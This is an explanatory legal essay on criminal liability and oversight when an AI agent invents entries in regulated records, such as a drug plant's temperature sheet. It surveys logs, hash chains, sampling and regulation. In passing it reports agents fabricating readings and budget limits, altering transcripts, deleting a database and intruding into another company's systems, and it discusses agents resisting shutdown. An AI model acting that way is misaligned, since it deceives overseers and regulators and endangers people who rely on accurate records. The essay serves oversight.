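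The right to do business could serve the same purpose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an arrangement in which registered agents can make legally protected transactions, and an agent that breaks the rules loses its registration. This is modeled on the medieval outlaw, who lost the protection of the courts. Others might even be free to seize the agent's assets. The operator could escape the penalty by starting a "new" agent with a clean record. Letting an agent's reputation follow its creator would remove the benefit of replacing the agent, but the penalty would then fall on the creator again.

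The more serious objection is that these proposals would have to give agents the interests that the penalties threaten. *Governing AI Agents* warns that an agent that values its own money may come into conflict with the people it works for, and one that values its freedom may resist being shut down. Suppose the cold-room agent has a budget that shrinks when cheese spoils and also when an inspector catches a false entry. The penalty for false entries gives it a reason to write 47, but the loss from spoiled cheese gives it a reason to write 39 that an agent with no budget would not have. The proposal therefore raises both S, the loss from the penalty, and g, the gain from lying. Whether the sheets become more accurate still depends on the size of each and on how often the inspector catches a lie.

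*Superintelligence and Law* also considers agents built to treat the law itself as a reason for action, so that they would comply without any sanction. This would raise m and leave S at zero. It also avoids giving the agent a stake of its own, which would give it a reason to lie. A developer can measure an agent's reluctance to lie by running it through the events of July 14 a thousand times, which is impossible with a human worker. The result is only useful if the agent behaves in the test as it does at work.

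## Who can be punished when an AI agent makes the false entry?

A drug company stores a medicine in a cold room that has to stay between 36°F and 46°F, and it uses an AI agent to keep the temperature record. The agent is supposed to query a sensor every hour and enter the result. At 3 a.m. one Sunday the sensor does not respond, but the record shows 41°F for that hour, which fits between the 41°F at 2 a.m. and the 42°F at 4 a.m. The room may well have been at 41°F, but the entry is false because it records a reading that never took place.

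A human worker who invents a reading knows it is false, so prosecutors can start with him. If an AI agent invents the reading, they cannot charge the agent, because section 1519 applies to "whoever knowingly" falsifies a record, which covers people and companies but not software. A conviction therefore depends on what the people around the agent knew.

### The manager ordered it

Suppose the agent left the line blank. FDA inspectors are due on Thursday, and the plant manager types an instruction to fill the gap with a number in range. He knows there was no reading and wants to mislead the inspectors, so he has the knowledge and intent that section 1519 requires, but the agent made the entry.

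Another provision, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), deals with this problem by making anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" as guilty as if he had done it himself, provided it would have been a crime for him to do it. Courts use this provision against people who commit crimes through an "innocent agent", someone who acts without a guilty mind. For example, a manager who dictates a false figure to an unsuspecting secretary is guilty, but the secretary is not. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think an AI system fits the secretary's role perfectly. Prosecutors might not need section 2(b), since a court could decide that a manager who used an AI system made the false entry himself, just as if he had used a pen.

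A vaguer order makes the case against the manager harder to prove. If he wrote only that he wanted no gaps by Thursday, he may have expected the agent to recover the reading from the sensor's memory. The Armstrong Coal prosecutors used a similarly ambiguous remark as evidence and failed, but they had to rely on a witness's account of it. Instructions to an AI agent are usually written, and the agent log may preserve their exact words.

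The company would be guilty too, because the manager was doing his job and trying to benefit his employer. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of corporate liability in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad. A policy against false entries probably wouldn't protect the company. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for something an employee had done against instructions.

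### The manager suspected and did not look

Suppose nobody gave an order. For weeks a technician has been emailing the manager that the sensor drops out at night, yet the sheets never have a gap. The manager suspects that the agent is inventing the missing readings. He could check in a few minutes by opening the agent log, but he leaves it closed and tells the technician to stop writing to him about the sensor.

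This is willful blindness, which courts accept in place of knowledge. In a leading case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a driver had brought marijuana over the Mexican border in a hidden compartment and claimed not to know what was in it. The Supreme Court borrowed the idea from criminal law for a patent case, *Global-Tech* (2011), and set out a two-part test. The person must believe there is a high probability that the fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The manager meets both parts, but he would not meet the second if he had just been too busy to read the log.

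Gervais and Nay go further, arguing that if a company declines to run practicable tests of how its AI system behaves under stress, a court may infer that it knew of the risk. This is persuasive when the company has already seen signs of trouble, but less so as a general rule. The technician's emails would make the manager believe that the three o'clock entry is probably invented, whereas reading that agents often misreport their work would, by itself, only give him a good reason to check the log.

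Prosecutors must also prove an act and an intent to influence a federal matter, and willful blindness establishes neither. The manager ordered nothing, and the agent would have made the same entries even if the manager had never become suspicious. The prosecutors' best evidence may be what he does on Thursday, when he hands the sheets to the inspectors. Because he is treated as knowing that the sheets are false, using them this way violates section 1001 if he also knew that doing so was unlawful. If he avoided the log in order to get through the inspection, a jury might also find that he covered up the false entries in violation of section 1519. The company would generally be guilty of any crime he committed.

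### Nobody knew

In the last version, the company told the agent to complete the sheet every hour and gave no instruction for a sensor failure. The agent invented a reading. The log contains the failed query, but nobody read it or had reason to be suspicious.

A charge under section 1519 now fails against everyone. The agent is not a "whoever". Section 2(b) requires a person who willfully caused the false entry, and the employee who set up the agent wanted true readings. Nobody was willfully blind, because nobody suspected anything. The company is responsible for its employees' crimes, but no employee committed one, and the agent has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to the company. At most, someone set up the agent carelessly, which is not enough for a crime that requires knowledge. An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' commentary, reaches the same conclusion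 about a hypothetical hospital whose billing agent, told to maximize receipts and obey the law, starts overcharging the government.

Prosecutors might try to show what the company knew by combining what several people knew. Suppose the technician knew that the sensor was dead from half past two until half past three, and a clerk who filed the sheet knew that it showed a reading for three o'clock, but neither knew both facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add up what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. By that method, the drug company knew the entry was false. But intentions are much harder to add up. The Mondaq article quotes another appeals court, which held that corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". Neither the technician nor the clerk had any wrongful intent.

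The developer that trained the model is even harder to prosecute. It may know that its agents sometimes invent data, but helping someone commit a crime generally requires wanting the crime to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, contrasts two prosecutions. Executives of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution ads, were convicted after its staff had edited ads and coached customers to get around its own rules. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer that sells a general-purpose agent is more like FedEx, but it would be more like Backpage if it advertised an agent that filled in every record even when the sensor failed.

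This protection lasts only until someone learns that the entry is false. If a supervisor notices the failed query in March, leaves the 41 in place and later shows the sheet to FDA, she is in much the same position as a ship's engineer who presents an oil record book he knows is false. The company therefore has an incentive not to check the agent's work. Checking can expose its staff to prosecution, while a company that never checks, and never has cause for suspicion, is safe from section 1519.

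### The exception for food and drugs

Under food and drug law, anyone who ships an adulterated food or drug commits a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove any state of mind. Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* (2025) describes this as one of the few true strict liability crimes in federal law. The drug company could be convicted even if nobody knew about the invented reading.

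One of its executives could be convicted too. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of a national supermarket chain that had stored food in a rodent-infested warehouse. He said he had delegated sanitation to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. He was fined a total of $250. FDA had warned him about the warehouse, but the offense does not require such knowledge. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that an officer has a defense if he was powerless to prevent the violation. At the drug plant, the obvious defendant would be the executive in charge of quality, who could have had the agent leave a blank whenever the sensor failed.

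The offense covers false records only indirectly, because the crime is shipping an adulterated drug. A drug counts as adulterated if its maker breaks the manufacturing rules, and those rules require records, so a prosecutor could argue that an invented temperature made the whole batch adulterated. That argument fails if the company never ships the batch. The exception also doesn't cover a ship's oil record book or a mine's dust samples.

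The government has also become less willing to prosecute strict liability offenses. In May 2025, *Executive Order 14294* (2025) declared criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses "disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil enforcement of strict liability offenses instead. It directed prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful, which leaves out cases where nobody knew. Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025) notes that the order does not change the underlying law. The order also gives defendants no right to have a case dismissed.

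The order covers federal regulations that carry criminal penalties. Section 1519 is a statute, so the order doesn't stop prosecutors from charging a manager who commissions a false entry. But the order does seem to cover a misdemeanor charge based on the drug manufacturing regulations. HHS (2026), FDA's parent department, responded by listing 14 criminal offenses in FDA's regulations. Seven were strict liability offenses, and the department promised to evaluate alternatives where appropriate. A drug executive may still get less leniency than a shopkeeper, because the order tells agencies to consider whether a potential defendant had specialized knowledge of the industry.

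It is hard to say how many prosecutions the order will prevent. A lawyer who sues food companies on behalf of poisoned customers found only 18 food-crime prosecutions in forty years (Marler Blog, *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the order's practical effect might be limited. Sidley expected a larger effect because the Justice Department was also disbanding the branch that had handled many of these cases.

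### The Purolea letter

In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The owner told investigators that she had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records. Investigators also found that she had never validated her manufacturing process, or shown that it reliably produces what it should. She replied that she had not known the law required this, because the AI agent had never told her.

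FDA did not accept that excuse in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, a warning letter dated April 2, 2026. It cited her failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of the manufacturing rules. The company had already stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear anything the agent produces.

This was a regulatory letter, not a prosecution, and FDA did not allege that anyone had falsified a record. A master production record is a set of instructions for making a drug, so an error in one is different from an invented account of what happened. The AI documents were only one of several problems. Investigators found insects in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter shows whom FDA holds responsible when an agent gets the rules wrong, and FDA did not need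 to prove what the owner knew.

Mandatory human review could also supply the guilty mind that is missing when nobody knew the entry was false. If a quality officer must certify that she reviewed the agent's sheets, and she signs without opening them, she has knowingly made a false statement of her own. The jail officers who signed for counts they had not made did much the same. But an honest reviewer might approve the 41, because it looks like every other entry. She would find the problem only by comparing the sheet with the agent log.

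The reviewer may also be blamed for failures she could not have prevented. Mukherjee and Chang cite the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been distracted by a streaming device, but she had not designed the car or decided to test it on public roads.

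### Should the rules on intent change?

One option is to leave the current rules as they are. Convicting someone of dishonesty when nobody was dishonest seems unfair, and regulators can already punish carelessness with civil penalties. The Mondaq article predicts that prosecutors will rely more on civil law for now, and that jurors will become more willing to find that people acted "knowingly" as they learn what using an AI agent involves. Until then, companies will still benefit under the current rules from never opening the log.

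The federal government has so far not changed these rules, even where it mentions AI agents. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that is later used for a crime or other unlawful purpose. It does not mention agents that make false records, and it does not change what prosecutors have to prove about intent.

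Computer crime law includes an offense that requires only recklessness about damage, but it also requires someone to access the computer intentionally. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggested that a developer might be liable under this provision if it had deliberately disabled safeguards. The paper noted that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Even on this theory, prosecutors would still have to find a person who meant the agents to get in.

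Gervais and Nay want the law to ask whether people were reckless in deploying an AI system, meaning that they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They also suggest that legislatures could make some dangerous deployments a crime even if no harm results. They support this with two experiments on AI agents. In 50 trials, agents that ran into repeated technical failures never switched to a different goal, though some gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits. Gervais and Nay argue that companies that know about such behavior cannot plausibly call it an accident.

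At the drug plant, this approach might reach an executive who knew that the agent invented data when a sensor failed and used the agent anyway. Congress would have to change the law first, because recklessness is not enough under section 1519. The harder problem is limiting recklessness, because once it is common knowledge that agents sometimes invent data, every company that uses one is aware of the risk. A jury would then mainly decide whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the question in an ordinary negligence case, except that the defendant could go to prison. Gervais and Nay themselves warn that stretching the guilty-mind requirement too far could undermine the credibility of criminal law, and they would keep it as a backstop.

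Mukherjee and Chang propose a way of gathering evidence called Operational Agency. A court would examine what the system was set up to pursue, what risks it could predict, and what safeguards it had. The court would use these as stand-ins for intent, foresight and reasonable care, and to trace responsibility to the people who made each choice. At the drug plant, it might find that the company rated the agent on how complete its sheets were, that the log contained a warning about the sensor, and that nothing prevented the agent from entering a number without a reading. Under this framework, the court would treat the developer as knowing about risks its own system had flagged.

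That would be useful evidence in a civil case, but it shows only what people should have known, and Section 1519 requires actual knowledge or willful blindness. Comparing the AI to an innocent agent does not help either, because that doctrine applies only when a guilty person is behind the innocent one. Mukherjee and Chang also accept that if the behavior was unforeseeable, nobody would be at fault under their framework.

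Slabe proposes a new crime for AI companies, modeled on a British law that punishes large organizations for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a certain threshold, but not what anyone knew. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe prefers this to a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat a company's AI system like an employee, whose acts count as the company's own. Under that approach, a company could be convicted even if it had been careful.

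The offense Slabe proposes would not cover most false records, because an invented temperature reading may never hurt anyone. It also might not cover the drug company, which deployed the agent but did not develop it. Congress could instead make it a crime for any company to fail to prevent false entries in records that the law requires, with the same defense for reasonable precautions. The company using the agent would then have to prove that it took those precautions. A small drug maker that bought its agent from a developer might have no good way to show that it had tested the agent properly.

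## What can support an AI agent's records if the agent cannot be deterred?

Fear of punishment won't make an agent with nothing to lose keep honest records, so an inspector needs other reasons to trust them. She can make false entries harder to hide, recheck some entries herself, threaten the companies around the agent with penalties, or insist that a person keep the record. Each either supplies a condition for deterrence, such as a real chance of getting caught, or makes deterrence unnecessary.

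### A log the agent cannot write to

When the cold-room agent requests a reading from the sensor, the cheese company can route the request through a separate program, often called a gateway, that passes it on and saves a copy of both the request and the answer. The agent has no password for the place where the gateway stores these copies. If the sensor returns 47 and the agent writes 39 on the sheet, both numbers are on file and the agent can't change either.

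If somebody compares the two numbers, they will almost certainly detect a false entry. This works even if the agent doesn't know its entry is false or doesn't care about getting caught, because comparing the numbers catches mistakes and lies equally well.

The gateway can also help identify who kept a record. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, describes a message board that several agents shared during a security incident. Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message did not prove who wrote it. Losey says the agents noticed this and discussed signing their messages. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the gateway holds a separate key for each run of the agent, one run can't sign as another.

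Losey would also have companies preserve the model's version, its permissions at the time, its tool use, and any messages carried over from earlier runs. At PocketOS, for example, the command that deleted the database is hard to understand without knowing that the agent's key permitted deletions.

A gateway records only what passes through it. If the agent finds another route to the temperature sheet, perhaps with a password that somebody left in a file, the log will miss what it does there. METR found altered transcripts, so developers also can't assume they have locked the agent out of the log. Even if the agent can't access the log, the cheese company can, so the inspector also needs some protection against the company.

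### Sealing the entries with a hash chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-size number that serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and almost any change to the text gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

A toy version can be computed on a pocket calculator. Each new fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous fingerprint and 89 times the new temperature. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is set to zero.

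| Date | Reading | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 13 | 38 | 0 × 7 + 38 × 89 = 3,382 | 382 |
| July 14 | 47 | 382 × 7 + 47 × 89 = 6,857 | 857 |
| July 15 | 38 | 857 × 7 + 38 × 89 = 9,381 | 381 |

Suppose that in August the manager changes the 47 to 39. Anyone who repeats the calculation for July 14 now gets 145, which doesn't match the 857 on file. If he replaces the 857 with 145, the calculation for July 15 gives 397 instead of the 381 on file. He can replace that and every later fingerprint until the whole chain is consistent again. To catch him, the inspector needs a copy of an original fingerprint, kept where he can't change it. If the plant's software emailed her the 381 on the night of July 15, the revised chain won't match it.

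The toy function is too weak for real use. The manager could keep his false 39 and change the July 15 reading to 94, and the last fingerprint would be 381 again. A function such as SHA-256, which gives a number of up to 78 digits, prevents this because nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking documents in this way to prove when each one had existed. A company they founded later published a fingerprint every week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, where no customer could alter it. A cheese plant could instead send a fingerprint to the inspector each night. The plant would then have less than a day to change an entry unnoticed, and a missing fingerprint would be easy to notice.

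A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the fingerprint left the plant, but not that the entry was true when the agent made it. If the agent writes 39 at six o'clock and the software seals the entry a second later, the chain preserves the false 39 just as it would have preserved a 47.

A hash chain would have exposed Thomas Trauger's backdated changes to the NextCard workpapers, as long as an outsider had held an early fingerprint. It would not have exposed the samples that a microbiologist invented at Laboratorios Jaloma, because those entries were false from the start. Nor would it have revealed the discharge missing from the *P/S Dream*'s oil record book. Although a chain exposes the removal of an entry, it can't show that one was never made unless the record has a fixed schedule, such as one reading an hour.

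To support the truth of the original entry, the plant has to prevent the record keeper from controlling the reading. For example, the sensor can sign each reading and send it directly to the inspector. Reported pollution rose sharply when Chinese cities made a similar change. However, a hash chain doesn't stop someone from distorting the readings by putting cotton in the sampler.

### Rechecking a sample

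The inspector can also pick some of the agent's entries and compare them with other evidence, such as a second thermometer that the agent can't read. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 entries, five of which are false, and she checks 60 at random. The first false entry has 940 chances in 1,000 of being one that she leaves alone. If she does leave it alone, the second has 939 chances in 999, and so on. The probability that she misses all five is

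940/1000 × 939/999 × 938/998 × 937/997 × 936/996 ≈ 0.73

She therefore finds at least one false entry about 27% of the time. To raise that to 95%, she has to check 450 of the 1,000 entries. If only one entry were false, she would need to check 950. Sixty checks work much better when falsification is frequent. If 50 entries were false, she would find at least one about 96% of the time.

Inspectors and auditors have long relied on small samples of the records people keep, even though a small sample is unlikely to include any particular false entry. One reason is that the risk of being checked can deter people from falsifying any entry, including those nobody reads. Suppose an inspector picks 60 of a worker's 1,000 entries at random. A false entry would save the worker $1,000 worth of trouble, but he would lose $50,000 in wages and fines if she caught it. Each entry has a 6% chance of being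 checked, so a false one would cost him $3,000 on average. He doesn't know which entries she will pick, so he tells the truth in all 1,000.

An agent with nothing to lose won't falsify fewer entries because an inspector checks a sample. If the inspector checks 60 entries, they will find an average of 0.3 of the agent's five false ones, and the others will stay in the record. That is roughly 6% of what they would find by checking every entry.

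Sampling can still measure how reliable the agent is. If the inspector checks 60 entries and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one entry in twenty is false. That is weak assurance when five bad mornings matter, but a larger sample would strengthen it. A single false entry can also help her find others, because every run of the agent uses the same model and may fail in the same way. If she finds that the agent invented a reading when the sensor failed, she can search the log for every other failed sensor query.

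The measurement is no longer reliable once the model changes. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that drug makers often rent a model that runs on its developer's computers, and that the developer can replace or adjust it without their noticing. If the model changes at the end of June, a sample of June's entries is poor evidence about July's.

An inspector who checks entries one at a time will miss some errors, however many entries he checks. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a client that used an AI tool to grade manufacturing problems by risk. The quality team approved every grade, and each one looked reasonable. When they compared several months of grades by site, they found that one site had never received a high one. The model had been trained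 on a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words from its training, such as "sterile", and gave a low or medium grade when they were missing. This is one consultant's story about an unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible. The cheese inspector should therefore plot the agent's readings over time as well as checking them one by one.

Light sampling works again if somebody who fears the result is responsible for the agent. Suppose the cheese company owes $100,000 for each false entry the inspector finds. If she checks 60 of the 1,000 entries, five false ones would cost the company $30,000 on average, so it could justify spending almost that much to find and correct them first. The company can also have software compare all the entries with the agent log.

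### Duties on the companies

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties of this sort on companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system and events that help companies monitor it. Under Article 19, the provider, which puts the system on the market, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the company that uses the system.

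A company that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Regulators consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they decide on a fine, but they don't have to prove that anyone knew an entry was false. The Act therefore lets regulators fine an identifiable party even when nobody had the criminal intent required for a prosecution under section 1519.

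These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and lifts.

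Even then, the Act probably won't help someone inspecting a cheese plant in Europe, because keeping a temperature sheet in a food plant is not among the listed uses. Articles 12, 19 and 26 also do not require a company to store its logs where the agent can't reach them, or to seal them with a hash chain. The six-month minimum is too short for an inspector who comes once a year, because a company could delete July's log in January, before she visits in March.

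### When a company loses the log

In the United States, a company that loses electronic records can also be penalized in a civil lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace what it lost. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge may presume that the information was unfavorable to that party (an "adverse inference"), tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

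Without that intent, the court can't draw the inference and may order only what is needed to repair any harm to the other side. Some courts used to allow an adverse inference for negligence, but the rule has barred this since 2015. The drafters reasoned that a record lost by accident is as likely to have helped the person who lost it as to have hurt him, whereas someone who destroys a record on purpose probably knows that it would hurt him.

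Suppose customers fall ill in February, and the cheese company should expect them to sue. Its software deletes agent logs after 30 days. The court can tell the jury to assume a deleted log was unfavorable to the company if the manager left the deletion running so that the log would disappear before the customers' lawyers asked for it, but not if everyone forgot the setting. Losey warns that companies that wait for a lawsuit before asking what records they have may find that the most important ones have already been deleted automatically.

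If the agent deletes the log, perhaps to free disk space, the customers would have to show that the company meant to deprive them of the log before they could get an adverse inference. The agent is not a party to the lawsuit, and a court that treated the agent's reasons as the company's would be doing something new. Like section 1519, the adverse inference therefore does not cover cases where no person meant the agent to destroy the record.

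### Will companies keep fewer logs?

A detailed log is useful to an inspector partly because it can incriminate the company. If regulators fine companies for what their logs reveal, a company might record less, as Union Pacific encouraged its accident investigators to do. This risk is greater with AI agents, because a company can often reduce logging by changing one setting and plausibly say it did so to save storage or protect its customers' privacy.

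If the law requires companies to keep logs, a missing log is itself a violation, and a regulator can punish the company without showing what the log would have contained. The penalty for a missing log has to be at least as heavy as the penalty for what the log might reveal. If a log would lead to a fine of €2 million and losing it costs €200,000, the company has a good reason to lose it. The AI Act avoids one version of this problem, because its fixed maximum fine is higher for breaching the logging duties (€15 million) than for giving misleading information to the authorities (€7.5 million).

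Retention rules are less effective when the log records little to begin with. A company can record that the agent ran at six o'clock but omit the sensor's reply, then argue that the reply was not relevant to any risk. The AI Act's wording is general enough to allow that argument. The food rules are more specific and require the actual values observed. A logging rule could similarly require the sensor query, the reply and the text the agent wrote.

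Requiring companies to keep logs also doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. Losey reports that OpenAI's investigation of a single incident involved more than seven billion logs. Criminal law currently gives companies an incentive to store logs without reading them. Regulators could weaken that incentive by reducing fines for companies that find false entries themselves and report them promptly.

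### Keeping language models out of the record

European drug regulators' draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing, *Annex 22*, would take the simpler approach of keeping language models away from important records altogether. PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, worked on the draft with the European Medicines Agency. The annex would supplement the European rules on good manufacturing practice, which also bind foreign factories that export to the EU.

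The draft allows AI models in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the models are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). According to the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They could still be used in non-critical applications if qualified staff are responsible for checking the output. As Drapeau notes, the draft never uses the word "agent", but an agent built on a language model would fall under the same exclusion.

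This rule would presumably bar the drug plant from using its agent, which invented a reading of 41°F when the sensor failed, because storage temperature directly affects the quality of the medicine. The plant would need a worker, or conventional software that copies the reading and leaves a blank if there isn't one. A worker is the kind of record keeper that criminal law was designed for. Conventional software can't choose to falsify the record, because it has no way to make up a plausible number unless a programmer gives it one.

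Requiring deterministic output makes a model easier to test and lets investigators reproduce errors. But it doesn't make the output true, because a deterministic model might write the same made-up value, such as 41, every time a query fails.

#### From the consultation to the current draft

The European Commission and PIC/S held a public consultation on the draft annex from July 7 to October 7, 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to consider allowing language models in critical applications under a strict, risk-based framework. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, had asked for the annex to set out expectations for models that learn during use or give variable output, rather than exclude them. Paris (2026), citing a conference talk by an EMA official, reported in *European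 GMP Regulations* that the drafters had finished reviewing the comments by April and that many of the comments opposed a categorical ban.

EMA then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafters reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, which announced the workshop, lists the questions. The agency asked how reliably guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a model can do, could prevent or detect fabricated data. It also asked whether there were critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether the annex needed its own rules against tampering with AI systems.

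Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the ban may not survive, but the agency has announced no such decision. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. On November 4, 2026, Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a consultation draft.

#### Is a person more reliable?

The best argument for a ban is that existing penalties and inspections work on people to some extent, while nobody has shown how to get the same assurance from a language model. Drapeau explains why the draft's tests for other models are hard to apply to language models. A drug company can't show that its test questions were absent from training data it has never seen. It also can't rely on the model's explanation of an answer, or treat the probability the model assigns to its words as the probability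 that they are true.

But people falsify drug records too, as happened at Ranbaxy and Laboratorios Jaloma, and a worker leaves no separate log of the readings he saw. Whether banning agents makes records more accurate depends on how often agents and people each make false entries. The draft would require any AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured the error rate of their human processes. Without that figure, a regulator could unknowingly replace an agent that makes five false entries in 1,000 with a worker who makes ten.

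A company might instead let the agent draft the record and have a person approve it, as FDA told Purolea to do. The draft annex contains a version of this for the AI models it permits. A company that has tested a model less thoroughly must monitor the people who use the model's output, and they may have to check every item. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) observes that reviewers who might be held responsible have little reason to skip anything, which could use up much of the time the AI saved.

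A reviewer's signature also provides little support if she can't recognize an invented reading. Drapeau would test reviewers on specific failures, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The drug company could mix ten invented temperatures into a set of practice sheets and count how many she finds. If she finds only two, the inspector knows that even her sincere approval is weak evidence that the readings are real.

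The substitutes cover different failures and put the cost on different people:

| Substitute | What it proves | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log stored out of the agent's reach | What the agent requested, received and wrote | Actions that bypass the gateway; wrong readings from the sensor | The operator |
| Hash chain, with fingerprints held by an outsider | That nobody changed or removed an entry after sealing | Entries that were false or missing from the start | The operator, though the cost is small |
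| Random sample | Roughly how many entries are false | Rare false entries; patterns that show only across many entries | Whoever does the checking |
| AI Act logging duties | That the company kept a log for the required period | Uses the Act does not list; sparse logs; false entries nobody looks for | Providers and deployers |
| Adverse inference | Nothing directly, but lets a court presume that deliberately lost records were unfavorable | Careless losses, and probably deletions by an agent that no person intended | The party that lost the records |
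| Ban on language models in critical records | If companies comply, that a person or conventional software made the entry | People's own false entries | Drug makers, through wages and lost savings |
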